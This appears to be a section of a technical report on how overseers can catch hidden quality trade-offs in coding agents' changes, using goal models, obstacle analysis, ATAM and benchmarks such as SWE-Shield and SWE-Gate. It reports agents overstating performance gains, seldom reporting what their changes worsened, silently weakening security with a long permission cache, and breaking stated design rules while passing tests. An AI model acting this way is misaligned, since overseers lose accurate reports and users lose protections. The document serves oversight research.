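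The example uses one-way links from the options because choosing option A defeats the subgoal about blocked accounts, but not choosing it doesn't prove that blocked accounts lose access. A goal that an option doesn't affect starts with full evidence in its favour from the old page. In the results below, the first letter of each pair shows the evidence for the goal and the second shows the evidence against it.

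| Goal | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The page loads in under 300 milliseconds | F, N | F, N | F, N | F, N |
| Only current customers see their orders | **N, F** | F, N | F, N | F, N |
| Each service can read only the customer data it needs | F, N | **N, F** | F, N | F, N |
| Saving an order is quick | F, N | F, N | F, N | **N, P** |
| All database access goes through one module | F, N | F, N | **N, F** | F, N |
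| Customers are happy to use the shop | P, P | P, P | P, N | P, P |
| The shop is easy to change | P, N | P, N | N, P | P, N |

The request covers only the first row, where the options are identical. They differ in the next four rows, which show a drawback for each option, including slower order saving under option D. The row for happy customers is much less useful because it shows the same weak conflict for A, B and D, although leaving a thief with access for an hour is far worse than saving an order two milliseconds more slowly. An overseer should therefore read the goals in the middle of the graph, where the losses are specific.

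The same kind of graph can help to show that a loss was avoidable. Sebastiani, Giorgini and Mylopoulos reverse the calculation by starting with the desired results at the top and searching for labels at the bottom that produce them. If the shop searched for an option that achieves the speed goal without any evidence against the goals on access, customer data and the database module, it would find option D.

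### Looking for ways a goal can fail

A goal in the graph may still be too vague or too optimistic to test. KAOS, which van Lamsweerde and colleagues developed, deals with this through obstacle analysis. An obstacle is a condition under which a goal fails. van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, define it with two requirements. Given the known facts about the domain, *O* is an obstacle to the goal *G* if:

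1. *O* and the facts together imply that *G* is false.
2. *O* doesn't contradict the facts.

Take the goal "only current customers see their orders". Let Sees(*p*, *a*) mean that person *p* sees the orders of account *a*, and let Current(*p*, *a*) mean that *p* is the customer who holds *a* and that the shop hasn't blocked it. The goal and its negation are:

Goal: at all times, for every *p* and *a*, if Sees(*p*, *a*) then Current(*p*, *a*)

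Negation: at some time, for some *p* and *a*, Sees(*p*, *a*) and not Current(*p*, *a*)

The next step is to work backwards from the negation to conditions that would make it true. KAOS normally does this while engineers are still writing the requirements, but an overseer with a finished change can add facts about the code. Two facts matter for option A. The page shows an account's orders to anyone whose login has a permission result less than 60 minutes old, and blocking the account doesn't delete that result. These suggest several candidates:

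- Someone opens the page with a stored permission after the shop has blocked the account. This is an obstacle. For example, a thief logs in at 12:00, the shop blocks the account at 12:05, and the thief reloads the page at 12:30.
- A thief uses a stolen password before the shop finds out. This is also an obstacle, but it was just as possible with the old page, so it isn't a loss caused by the change.
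- A visitor who has never logged in has a stored permission. This would defeat the goal, but it contradicts the fact that the page stores a permission only after a login, so it fails the second requirement.

The first obstacle is the one the tests missed, and it can be written directly as a new test that logs in, blocks the account, and reloads the page.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier also define a list of obstacles as complete if ruling them all out guarantees the goal. Whether a list meets this definition depends on what is known. In their example, based on a real aircraft incident, software was supposed to enable reverse thrust whenever the plane was moving on the runway. It relied on the wheels turning as the sign of movement. That assumption fails if the wheels aren't out, if they are blocked, or if the plane is aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water). The list is complete only if nothing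 else can stop the wheels from turning. Engineers who had never heard of aquaplaning could have made a shorter list and thought it complete.

The analysis could go on indefinitely, so van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend starting from the most specific goals and being exhaustive only for high-stakes goals such as security and safety. They also list ways to resolve an obstacle. The shop could prevent it by deleting stored permissions whenever it blocks an account. It could also weaken the goal to allow five minutes of leftover access, or accept the obstacle and limit the harm, for example by recording what the thief viewed so it can warn the customer.

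### Using language models to build the graph

Drawing a goal model by hand for every request would take far longer than making many of the changes, so a language model is a natural choice for the task. Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025), in *Generative Goal Modeling*, tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, on 34 interviews in which students asked one another how they used various applications. The interviewers had already listed the goals they found. GPT-4o read each transcript ten times in short, overlapping pieces, and a clustering program grouped similar goals to reduce duplicates.

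Of the 279 goals, the interviewers and GPT-4o both found 173, the interviewers alone found 76, and GPT-4o alone found 30. Sharfuddin and Breaux report the shared portion, 62.0%, as the match. GPT-4o found about 69% of the interviewers' goals. When the researchers checked the model's goals against the transcripts, only two had no support.

GPT-4o then built goal models for 15 of the interviews. The researchers checked 550 pairs of goals and agreed with GPT-4o on 72.2% of them. It was right about 227 of the 300 refinement links it had drawn, and it had missed a link in 80 of the other 250 pairs. That is better than guessing, which would get about half right, but an overseer would still have to check every link.

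People also struggle with the task. When the two researchers first labelled 50 pairs independently, their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.288 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After they wrote four rules for what counts as a refinement, kappa rose to 0.711 on another 50 pairs. A project that wants consistent goal models probably needs similar rules, no matter who draws the models.

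The experiment doesn't show whether a model can find goals that nobody mentioned, because the extraction prompt limited GPT-4o to goals it could trace to the interview. The later prompt asked for two or three implied goals, but mainly to group the existing ones. The experiment also didn't test conflicts, obstacles, or "help" and "hurt" links, which matter most for finding trade-offs.

An earlier pilot is more encouraging on unmentioned goals. In *Semantic API Alignment*, Feldt and Coppola (2024) gave GPT-4 a short description of CatWatch, an application that collects statistics about GitHub projects. The description didn't mention security or privacy, but the model proposed "Ensure Data Security and Privacy Compliance" as one of six main goals and split it into encrypting data and controlling who can access them. Neither subgoal matched any function in CatWatch's API. The researchers suggested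 filtering out such goals because they wanted to match goals to functions, but an overseer would want to keep them. The pilot covered one application, needed a lot of manual guidance, and sometimes lost goals between steps without explanation.

Both studies used models far behind today's. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on finding and explaining links between documents in an industrial software project. They also tested smaller models on classifying and writing requirements. Results ranged from moderate to high across tasks, and no model was best at all of them. They didn't test goal models, but finding the discussion that explains a project goal is a closely related skill. For now, it is reasonable to have a language model suggest goals and links for a person to accept or reject,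 since a wrong suggestion takes little time to reject, but a loss can go unnoticed if a goal is missing.

### How far to trust the graph

One fair criticism is that the strengths of the links are judgements. In the example, option A breaks a goal and option D only hurts one because someone drew the links that way. Van Lamsweerde accepts much of this criticism, noting that labels quickly become inconclusive higher up the graph, that they have no clear meaning in terms of what the system does, and that the method treats all the lowest softgoals as equally important.

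His answer is to measure. Each softgoal gets a fit criterion, a measurable statement of how far the system must satisfy it, and a gauge variable, the quantity to measure. If *T* is the ideal value of that quantity, *V* the value under an option and *M* the highest acceptable value, the option's score is

1 − |*T* − *V*| / *M*

For the shop, the gauges could be the minutes of leftover access and the extra milliseconds for saving an order, each with an ideal of 0 and, as before, a limit of 5. Option A, with 60 minutes of leftover access, scores 1 − 60/5 = −11 on access. Option D, with 2 extra milliseconds, scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 on saving. A negative score here means the loss exceeds the shop's limit, so the scores distinguish the two options that had the same label in the row for happy customers.

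In the meeting example, measurement also separated the options that had tied at U, with email scoring 0.74 overall and electronic calendars 0.55. But these totals are weighted sums, so they can hide a trade-off, as the total in Pan's benchmark can.

A single number can also hide variation. Letier and van Lamsweerde developed a heavier method that describes each quantity with a probability distribution, so that an analyst can calculate how often a system meets a goal. Under option A, the leftover access depends on when the page last checked the permission. If the shop is equally likely to block the account at any point in the hour after that check, the thief keeps access for 30 minutes on average, and for no more than five minutes in 5/60, or about 8%, of cases. Option A would therefore fail a goal of at most five minutes in 99% of cases. This result is more informative than "break", but it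 is only as accurate as the assumption about timing, and someone has to estimate a distribution for each goal.

Size is a more practical problem because, as Sharfuddin and Breaux point out, thirty goals make 435 pairs that might need a link. Supakkul's *Label Propagation* describes a toolkit that passes labels up the graph automatically once the user has labelled a goal. The remaining work is drawing the links and keeping them up to date. Broad goals change less often than the requirements beneath them, so a project can keep one graph and add only the options for each new request. For a small change, the overseer might look only at the goals connected to the code it touches. None of the studies measures whether this saves more work than it creates.

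The hardest problem is a goal that nobody thought of. Suppose the shop's graph had no goal about customer data. Option B would then have no evidence against it, while option D would still have slower order saving counted against it. The graph would miss the loss of privacy and make option B, which causes it, look like the best of the four.

Checking the graph against a list of quality attributes, with privacy added, would catch this gap. More specific goals can come from asking why the existing code is the way it is, obstacle analysis, rules in past code reviews, and the concrete scenarios that software architects collect from a system's users and maintainers. Every loss that an overseer discovers later should also go into the graph as a goal, so that the next change is checked against it.

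## Finding the decisions where quality attributes conflict

A goal model shows which goals each option helps or hurts. But a real change usually combines several decisions, and an overseer needs to know which of them help one quality attribute but hurt another. Software architects have the same problem with whole systems. One of their methods for solving it is the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), which Kazman, Klein and Clements developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and describe step by step in *ATAM* (2000).

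A coding agent's change often reaches far enough to warrant a method designed for whole architectures. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 performance fixes by six coding agents. The most common remedy was caching, as in option A, and 46% of the fixes revised a group of related files. In an earlier study of human fixes in 13 projects, the share was 27%, although the two samples are too different for a strict comparison.

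### How an ATAM evaluation works

An evaluation brings together the people who build a system and the people who depend on it, such as architects, managers, customers, users, maintainers and testers. There may be as few as three of them or as many as 50. A separate team of evaluators leads them through nine steps:

1. The evaluators explain the method.
2. The project manager presents the business goals.
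3. The architect presents the design.
4. The architect names the main approaches in the design, such as a backup processor for reliability. Nobody analyses them yet.
5. The evaluators, architects, managers and customer representatives build a utility tree, which is a ranked set of concrete quality requirements.
6. The evaluators question the architect about how the design meets the highest-ranked requirements.
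7. The whole group suggests more requirements and votes on them.
8. The evaluators test the design against the winners, in the same way as in step 6.
9. The evaluators present their findings.

A small group usually spends a day on the first six steps. The architects then fill gaps in the documentation during a break of several weeks, after which the full group meets for two days.

Each person gets votes equal to 30% of the number of suggestions, rounded up, so 18 suggestions give everyone six votes. The evaluators then compare the result with the utility tree. Architects and key developers build most of the tree, so if a requirement gets many votes but is missing from it, they probably overlooked that requirement. This kind of oversight is even more likely with a coding agent, because a request often comes from one person.

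The evaluators look for the decisions that each quality attribute depends on, so that the architects know where to do more detailed work. They don't try to predict exactly how the system will perform.

### Turning quality requirements into scenarios

ATAM expresses each requirement as a scenario, because a statement like "the system shall be secure" is too vague to test. The scenarios in the 2000 version have three parts: a stimulus, the conditions in which it occurs, and a measurable response. A later textbook chapter, *System Quality Attributes*, expands this to six parts, a template that arc42's *Specify quality requirements* credits to Len Bass and colleagues at the same institute. Two scenarios for the order-history page could look like this:

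| Part | Security scenario | Performance scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the stimulus | Someone with a stolen password | A customer |
| Stimulus | Reloads the order history | Opens the order history |
| Environment | The shop has blocked the account since they logged in | Normal traffic |
| Artifact (the part of the system affected) | The page and its permission check | The page |
| Response | The page refuses to show the orders | The page shows the orders |
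| Response measure | Within five minutes of the block | In under 300 milliseconds on average |

The environment matters a great deal in the security scenario, because it describes the case that the shop's tests leave out.

Kazman and colleagues distinguish three types of scenario. Use case scenarios describe normal use of the finished system. Growth scenarios describe changes that the owners expect to make, such as adding a message type with less than a week of one person's work. Exploratory scenarios put the design under extreme stress, such as the failure of half the servers. Growth scenarios are especially useful for maintainability, since a reviewer can trace an expected change through the code and count the places that need edits. Tracing a database change this way would catch option C, which adds a second place to edit.

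The utility tree groups the scenarios by quality attribute and gives each one two ratings: its importance to the system's success and the difficulty of achieving it. The ratings are only high (H), medium (M) or low (L), because Kazman and colleagues found that people couldn't make finer distinctions reliably. In one of their examples, "Deliver video in real time" has the rating (H, M). The shop's tree might contain these scenarios:

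| Quality attribute | Scenario | Importance, difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The order history loads in under 300 milliseconds on average | H, M |
| Security | A blocked account loses access within five minutes | H, L |
| Privacy | The shop adds a new service, which can read only the customer data it needs | H, M |
| Maintainability | A developer moves the shop to another database by editing one module | M, L |

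Architects often spend most of their time on scenarios that are both important and difficult. An overseer should give importance more weight than difficulty. For example, the security scenario is easy to achieve while the page checks permissions on every visit, but an agent can break it with a few lines of code.

### Risks, non-risks, sensitivity points and trade-off points

The analysis produces four kinds of finding:

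- A **risk** is a decision that may cause problems, or an important decision that nobody has made. If a team has no clear rules for where to put business logic, for example, developers may write the same function in several places and make the system harder to change.
- A **non-risk** is a good decision that depends on certain assumptions. A one-second deadline may be safe if messages arrive once a second and each takes less than 30 milliseconds to process.
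- A **sensitivity point** is a property of the design on which one quality attribute strongly depends. The confidentiality of a private network might depend on the number of bits in its encryption keys.
- A **trade-off point** is a sensitivity point for more than one attribute. Stronger encryption improves confidentiality but takes longer to process, so if messages are confidential and also have a strict deadline, the level of encryption is a trade-off point.

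The same decision can appear under more than one heading. By the end of an evaluation, the team should have classified every sensitivity point and trade-off point as a risk or a non-risk, depending on the value the architects chose.

The non-risks are useful for checking an agent's work. Suppose the shop had recorded that a stolen password was a manageable problem because staff could block the account and the page checked permissions on every visit. Option A makes the second assumption false. An overseer could compare each change with the recorded assumptions and reopen the question if one no longer held, even if no test failed.

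Risks can also come from decisions that nobody made. The agent behind option A may never have considered what should happen to a stored permission when the shop blocks an account. A reviewer has no line of code to object to, but can still list the missing decision as a risk.

### A trade-off that its builders had missed

Kazman and colleagues illustrate the method with a system for controlling troops on a battlefield, with some details changed to protect the customer. A commander's computer acted as the server for up to 25 soldiers' computers, and all of them shared a radio channel that carried 9,600 bits per second. One soldier's computer was the backup server. If it took over, no other computer would become the new backup, so two accurate hits could disable the whole system.

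More backups would make the system more reliable, but each needs regular updates over the radio. The evaluators calculated that each backup's updates would use about 1% of the channel's capacity, before counting acknowledgements and repeated messages. The slow radio was already the main cause of delay, so the number of backups was a trade-off point between availability and performance.

They also estimated that a soldier's computer would need about 216 seconds to collect the data for taking over. The project had set no limit for this, so the evaluators used its 300-second limit for starting the system. They reported that going from 25 to 35 soldiers would add about 90 seconds and break the limit. But their message sizes give 7.5 seconds per soldier, or 75 seconds for the ten added soldiers, which would keep the total just within the limit. With either figure, the takeover time depends heavily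 on the number of soldiers, and the purpose of the analysis is to find such dependencies.

The contractor hadn't known about the trade-off. At the first meeting, its team had proposed no scenarios about performance or availability because it was mainly worried about future changes to message formats. The evaluation also showed that an enemy could identify the commander and the backup without decrypting anything, because those two computers exchanged far more data than the others. Adding more backups would hide this pattern.

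The contractor's trade-off was silent in much the same way a coding agent's can be. The team had concentrated on one attribute and hadn't worked out how its design affected the others. Evaluators found the conflict by asking about each attribute in turn, without needing to know why the team had missed it.

### Applying the method to one change

ATAM doesn't cover individual code changes. The following adaptation keeps its scenarios and its idea of a trade-off point but replaces the meetings with four steps that one reviewer or program could carry out. Nobody has tested this proposal on agents' changes.

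1. List the decisions in the change. A decision is anything the agent could have done differently while still meeting the request, including questions it left open.
2. For each decision, select the scenarios in the utility tree that it could affect.
3. Estimate the response measure in each scenario with and without the decision.
4. Flag any decision that improves one attribute and makes another worse by more than the project tolerates.

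In the notation of the working definition, let Q_i(*a*) be the score of the agent's change *a* on attribute *i*, and let *a* − *d* be the same change without decision *d*. The effect of the decision is

ΔQ_i(*d*) = Q_i(*a*) − Q_i(*a* − *d*)

The reviewer flags a decision *d* if it improves one attribute *i* (ΔQ_i(*d*) > 0) by more than the measurement noise and worsens another attribute *j* by more than its tolerance t_j (ΔQ_j(*d*) < −t_j).

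For option A, the list might look like this:

| Decision | Scenarios affected | Estimated effect | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the result of a permission check | Page speed, blocked account | Faster page, later loss of access | Yes |
| Keep the result for 60 minutes | Page speed, blocked account | Fewer slow page loads, up to an hour of leftover access | Yes |
| Keep the results in the web server's memory | Page speed, memory use | Faster page, slightly more memory | No, within tolerance |
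| What to do with the result when the shop blocks the account (left open) | Blocked account | The result stays valid | Yes, as a missing decision |

The agent's pull request will often lack the measurements needed for the third step. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) examined 1,130 performance pull requests from agents and the same number from people. About four-fifths of each group described some form of validation. Of those, only 50.9% of the agents' pull requests and 52.4% of the human ones included a performance measurement. Measurements of what the change made worse were rare in both groups. An overseer will therefore usually have to measure both what improved and what got worse.

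The benefit needs checking as much as the harm. Qi and colleagues reran 30 agent fixes that projects had merged. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three improved performance by less than promised, and nine had no significant benefit or made performance worse. If option A were one of those nine, the shop would have weakened its security without a significant performance gain.

Removing one decision at a time can miss a loss that two decisions each cause on their own. Suppose the agent stored permissions for an hour in the page and also in the shop's login service. Removing only one of these copies would still leave the thief with up to an hour of access, so the calculation would not attribute the loss to either decision. The reviewer should also compare the whole change with the previous version. If the whole change makes an attribute worse but no single decision seems responsible,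 the reviewer can try removing decisions in pairs.

### How long should a permission last?

The most interesting decision in option A is how long to store the permission, because the agent could have chosen a different length of time. Suppose the old page takes 900 milliseconds, of which 700 go to the permission check and 200 to everything else. The check searches the whole order table to confirm who owns the orders. Option D can keep the check because its index speeds up this search.

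Let *L* be the lifetime in minutes and *v* the average number of times per minute that a logged-in customer loads the page. If the loads come at random times, each full check is followed by an average of *vL* loads that reuse its result. One load in every 1 + *vL* therefore needs the full check, and the average load time in milliseconds is

200 + 700 / (1 + *vL*)

A blocked account can keep its access for at most *L*. The table gives both results for customers who load the page every two minutes on average (*v* = 0.5) and every 30 seconds (*v* = 2).

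| Lifetime | Average load time, every two minutes | Average load time, every 30 seconds | Longest leftover access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (old page) | 900 ms | 900 ms | 0 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 400 ms | 264 ms | 5 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 282 ms | 223 ms | 15 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 223 ms | 206 ms | 60 minutes |

A longer lifetime makes the page faster and the shop less secure, so the lifetime is a trade-off point. If the page loads every two minutes, the lifetime has to exceed 12 minutes to bring the average under 300 milliseconds. The shop tolerates only five minutes of leftover access, so no lifetime meets both requirements. If the page loads every 30 seconds, any lifetime over three minutes brings the average under 300 milliseconds, so a lifetime of four or five minutes meets both requirements.

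The agent's choice of a 60-minute cache is hard to justify in either case. With a load every two minutes, a 15-minute cache already meets the speed target. Extending it to 60 minutes saves another 59 milliseconds, which nobody requested, and gives a thief up to 45 more minutes.

The averages also depend on how people use the page. A customer who opens it once a day waits 900 milliseconds for the full check every time, whichever of these lifetimes the shop chooses. A timer that reloads the page repeatedly would mostly measure loads that reuse a stored result, and could show a large improvement that few customers would notice. The performance scenario should state how often customers load the page, because "normal traffic" is too vague to reveal this problem.

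Another decision could remove the conflict. If blocking an account also deletes its stored permission, the leftover access falls to almost nothing however long the cache lifetime is, and the shop can choose a lifetime for speed alone. But the code that blocks accounts then has to depend on the cache, which makes the shop a little harder to maintain. The reviewer would add this decision to the list and check it against the maintainability scenarios.

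### Why a single quality score can hide the conflict

Rejecting only the changes that lower a combined quality score can miss trade-offs. In Pan's weighted total for generated applications, for example, a gain in speed can exactly cancel a new security finding. The weights are 0.36 for maintainability, 0.24 for security, 0.16 for robustness, and 0.12 each for efficiency and resource usage. Pan and colleagues derived them by comparing the attributes in pairs, following an order of importance from an earlier survey of experts.

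The speedup needed to offset an additional high-risk security finding depends on how many such findings the reference project already has. If it has two, a third finding in the generated code lowers the security score from 1 to 0.75 and the total score by 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06. Cutting the run time from twice the reference project's to the same as the reference project's raises the efficiency score from 0.5 to 1, which adds the 0.06 back.

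In each row below, the generated code starts with as many findings as the reference and then gains one more.

| High-risk findings in the reference | Fall in the total | Gain in speed that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | From failing the speed tests to matching the reference |
| 2 | 0.06 | From 2 times the reference's run time to the same |
| 10 | 0.02 | From 1.2 times the reference's run time to the same |

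A new flaw therefore counts a sixth as much in a project whose reference has ten findings as in one whose reference has none, even though it is just as useful to an attacker who needs only one way in. A modest gain in speed is enough to hide the flaw.

Sometimes even the separate security score stays the same when code gains security findings. Pan and colleagues cap each ratio at 1 so that one unusually good result can't dominate the total. If the reference has two findings and the generated code has none, the generated code can gain two without lowering its security score. The cap is reasonable for comparing language models, but an overseer checking a change should compare the raw counts before and after it.

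Changing the weights would change how large a gain in one attribute is needed to offset a loss in another, but it would not remove the problem. As long as both weights are positive, a large enough gain can still offset the loss, unless the improving attribute's score is already at the cap. When Pan and colleagues left security out of their ranking of 16 models, the order barely changed (the rank correlation with the original was 0.994, where 1 means the same order). They treat this as evidence that the ranking is stable, but it also means that security has little effect on the ranking.

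Static analysis may not even flag the hour-long cache in Option A. The total would then include the gain from the faster page but no security loss for that gain to cancel.

In the battlefield example, Kazman and colleagues also wrote overall quality as a function of modifiability, availability and performance, but they never defined the function or calculated a value. They recognised the trade-off by analysing availability and performance separately and finding the number of backups in both analyses. An overseer can do the same by setting a limit for each attribute and looking for decisions that affect more than one attribute.

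### Automating the evaluation

A conventional ATAM takes far too long to repeat for every change, so researchers have tried giving parts of it to language models. In *Supporting architecture evaluation for ATAM scenarios with LLMs*, Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues (2025) compared Microsoft Copilot with students on a software architecture course. They excluded two of the nine student groups for poor scenarios. Copilot read the other seven groups' documents and answered four prompts about risks, sensitivity points, trade-offs and the choice of scenarios.

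In all seven groups, Copilot listed more trade-offs than the students. One group had identified only the conflict between security and performance, while Copilot listed six conflicts for the same project. But the researchers didn't check how accurate the extra trade-offs were or how much they mattered, so we can't tell how many were real. Some involved cost or usability, which the students had been told to ignore. The documents may also have included the students' own answers, in which case Copilot only had to add to them.

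*Agents as Architecture Evaluators* (Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan, 2026) goes further by having language models play all the roles in an evaluation. A customer agent answers questions about the system, a manager agent proposes scenarios, and an architect agent rejects those that conflict with the system's constraints. An evaluation agent then lists the risks, non-risks, sensitivity points and trade-off points. The agents exchange their work through a shared file, and an ordinary program decides which one runs next.

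The researchers tested this on 18 published ATAM evaluations, using three models from 2025. The most expensive run cost about $0.40, and the average ATAM run took less than five minutes with every model. They estimated that the equivalent human work would take one person three to four weeks, or $5,000 to $10,000. At $0.40 a run, a project could afford to evaluate every substantial change.

The quality of the agents' evaluations was less impressive. Human raters scored completeness from 1 to 5, based on how many of the important risks and sensitivity points in the original evaluation also appeared in the agents' version. The average was 3.2 for DeepSeek v3.2, 3.5 for Gemini 3 Flash and 3.6 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A language model acting as judge gave Claude a higher score of 4.3. The human raters were two of the paper's three authors, so even their scores may be somewhat favourable.

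The task was also easier than a real evaluation because the agents received clean, structured summaries of the published cases, sometimes with draft scenarios included, while a real project has incomplete and contradictory documents. Kakran and colleagues therefore describe the results as a likely best case. The models may also have seen some of the published evaluations during training. But newer models are much stronger, and even the ones tested sometimes found something the human evaluation had missed. In a case about a military simulation called Wargame 2000, for example, Claude proposed a scenario about how long realistic missile simulations would take to run.

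The most serious practical problem was that the agents listed too many minor risks. They often put details such as mismatched software dependencies ahead of structural problems, and a reviewer reading a long list of small warnings may miss the important one. Kakran and colleagues suggest giving the agents clearer business priorities. For code changes, the importance ratings in a utility tree could provide these priorities. A model could list every decision and its possible effects, and a program could then keep only the decisions that affect a highly rated scenario.

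People would still have to set the ratings. *Bridging Requirements and Architecture* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that designs architectures and writes an evaluation based on ATAM. The paper treats that evaluation as preliminary material for human architects. The six practitioners interviewed for it found the designs useful as first drafts but wanted people to validate the trade-offs. That is sensible for the shop too. A model can estimate that a 15-minute cache saves 618 milliseconds per load, but the shop has to decide whether that saving is worth giving a thief 15 minutes of access.

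## Turning unwritten project rules into checks

An overseer can check a change only against requirements that somebody has identified. In many projects, the most specific requirements exist only in code reviews, where one developer asks another to solve a problem differently before the project accepts the change. These requirements are design constraints, which limit how people and agents may change the code, beyond what the code must do. An agent that sees only the request and the current code may never learn of them. Researchers have begun to extract them from old reviews and turn them into checks on agents' work.

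### Extracting rules from reviews

The Django bug, in which distinct() passed every test but failed on PostgreSQL, shows why such a rule can go untested. In the project's discussion of the bug, *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield*, a reviewer pointed out that a later patch had no test for the failure. Another developer replied that the failure was hard to test. PostgreSQL couldn't compare some of the values, so it couldn't tell which results were duplicates.

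Yu and colleagues built a tool called DesignHunter to collect this kind of knowledge from pull requests. It works in two stages:

1. **Extract suggestions.** A language model reads each review discussion six comments at a time and lists the design suggestions with the reviewers' reasons. DesignHunter then compares the code under discussion with the final version, and a model judges whether the project adopted the suggestion. Rejected suggestions stay in the collection because they may describe useful alternatives.
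2. **Combine them into constraints.** DesignHunter groups similar suggestions, mainly by meaning but also by whether they come from the same discussion or pull request. A language model merges those that address the same problem and separates the rest. Every constraint keeps links to the original comments, so a person can check where it came from.

A finished constraint describes a problem and one or more ways to solve it. Each option has a reason, a condition for using it, and example code. A simplified constraint for the Django bug might look like this:

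| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem | A database query returns the same result more than once |
| Option and reason | Use Exists(), because distinct() fails when the database can't compare the values |
| Condition | The code has to work on PostgreSQL |
| Example code | The query before and after the change |

Without the condition, the rule would raise false alarms in projects that use another database, where distinct() may be fine.

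DesignHunter extracted 10,885 constraints, and two experienced developers accepted 90.4% of a sample of 374. Matching constraints to particular issues was less reliable. Of 2,458 proposed matches, human reviewers kept 1,787, or 73%, and rejected the rest as irrelevant, too vague or poorly supported. The matches they kept cover 495 issues in six projects and form a benchmark called SWE-Shield. An overseer who skipped the manual review could expect about one bad match in four.

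Real oversight is also harder because an overseer checking a new change can use only earlier reviews. Some of SWE-Shield's constraints come from the review of the pull request that fixed the issue, and an agent can hardly be blamed for breaking a rule that nobody had stated yet.

### What passing the tests says about the rules

SWE-Shield uses language models to judge whether a patch follows a constraint, because there are often many ways to follow one. Three models independently label the constraint as satisfied, violated or, if it doesn't apply to the patch, neutral. The final label is satisfied or violated if at least two models chose that label, and neutral otherwise.

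Two human experts checked the judgments on 318 patches and agreed with 80.8% of them. Yu and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.79. With three labels, 80.8% agreement can't produce a kappa above about 0.75, so the two figures probably come from different comparisons. Because the experts disagreed with about one judgment in five, small differences between agents mean little.

The agents, which ran on models from 2025, passed the tests on 70% to 77% of the issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software issues. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the best agent passed 43%. Across both sets, only 33% to 50% of patches satisfied every applicable constraint. Another 36% to 43% violated at least one, and no constraint applied to the rest.

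Yu and colleagues used a statistic called Cramér's V to test whether patches that pass the tests are also more likely to satisfy the constraints. It ranges from 0, for no association, to 1, for a perfect one. The strongest association was for an agent called Lingxi, whose published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Satisfied every applicable constraint | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 62 | 108 |
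| Failed the tests | 17 | 55 |

In total, 170 of the 242 patches passed the tests and 79 satisfied the constraints. If the two results were unrelated, we would expect 170 × 79 / 242 = 55.5 patches to do both, compared with the actual 62. The chi-squared statistic, χ², combines the gaps between the actual count *O* and the expected count *E* in all four cells. With a standard correction for two-by-two tables, it is

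χ² = Σ (|*O* − *E*| − 0.5)² / *E* = 3.24

For a table of this size with *N* patches,

V = √(χ² / *N*) = √(3.24 / 242) = 0.116

The other six values were all below 0.07. Even for Lingxi, 36% of the patches that passed the tests satisfied the constraints, compared with 24% of those that failed, and a gap that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.07). The right-hand column also includes patches with no applicable constraint, which makes the comparison somewhat less clear. Still, a passing test suite gives an overseer very little reason to think that a change follows the project's design rules.

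Yu and colleagues found that some patches written and approved by developers also broke relevant constraints, but they didn't measure how often, so these results don't show that agents are worse than people.

### Proving that a violation was avoidable

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds each task around a repair that fixes the issue and satisfies the constraints. This ensures that the agent can do both, which an approved patch alone doesn't show because even an approved patch can break a constraint. The benchmark has 303 tasks in 75 Python projects.

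They also start from review comments, but keep only rules that a program can test. A language model finds a suitable place for the rule in another project, plants a bug there, and writes one test for the bug and another for the rule. In one task, a function that exports data to Stata, a statistics program, silently accepts a data type it doesn't support. The functional test checks that the function now raises an error, and the constraint test checks that the error message names the type.

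Each task must produce the following results before He and colleagues accept it:

| Version of the code | Functional test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| Original project | Pass | Not required |
| Project with the planted bug | Fail | Not required |
| Non-compliant repair | Pass | Fail |
| Compliant repair | Pass | Pass |

The first two rows show that the functional test detects the bug. The non-compliant repair shows that a patch can fix the bug without satisfying the rule. In the Stata task, this repair could raise an error with a generic message.

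The compliant repair proves that any violation was unforced. In the notation of the working definition, let Q(*x*) be 1 if version *x* passes the constraint test and 0 if it fails, and let the reference *r* be the compliant repair. If an agent's repair *a* passes the functional test but fails the constraint test, then

Q(*r*) − Q(*a*) = 1 − 0 = 1

This is a loss under any tolerance below 1, and choosing *r* would have avoided it while still fixing the bug. However, the proof depends on the tests, and the compliant repair might be slower or harder to maintain in a way that neither test measures.

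He et al. gave four models the rule along with the bug report. The models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, and 221 of these (34%) broke the rule. Even GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, broke it in 30% of its passing repairs. The experiment didn't measure whether the models reported these violations, so we don't know how many were silent.

The three stronger models had particular trouble with rules that required them to apply a fix beyond the reported case or to clean up resources such as open files. They did better on rules about argument order. A narrow repair can easily miss other cases that need the same fix, so an overseer should look beyond the lines the agent edited.

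### Does stating the rules solve the problem?

Stating a rule reduces violations, but many remain. When He and colleagues withheld the rule, 49% of working repairs broke it, compared with 34% when they provided it. The number of repairs that both worked and followed the rule rose from 360 to 423, but the total number that worked fell from 706 to 644, possibly because the extra requirement made the task harder. Each model attempted each task only once under each condition, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

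The improvement was smaller in SWE-Shield, where giving agents the relevant constraints cut the violation rate by at most 6.35 percentage points. Yu and colleagues asked the agents to revise their own patches, and three of the four models passed fewer tests afterward. In one case, the constraint was to reuse the project's existing functions, but the agent did so only in some situations and wrote its own version for the others.

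Long lists of rules are even harder for agents to follow. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 358 tasks with 2,836 explicit constraints, about eight per task. Typical constraints required the agent to reproduce a bug before fixing it, edit only certain files, or report which commands it had run. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 running in a coding tool called Cline, followed 70.1% of the constraints but passed every check in only 19.0% of tasks.

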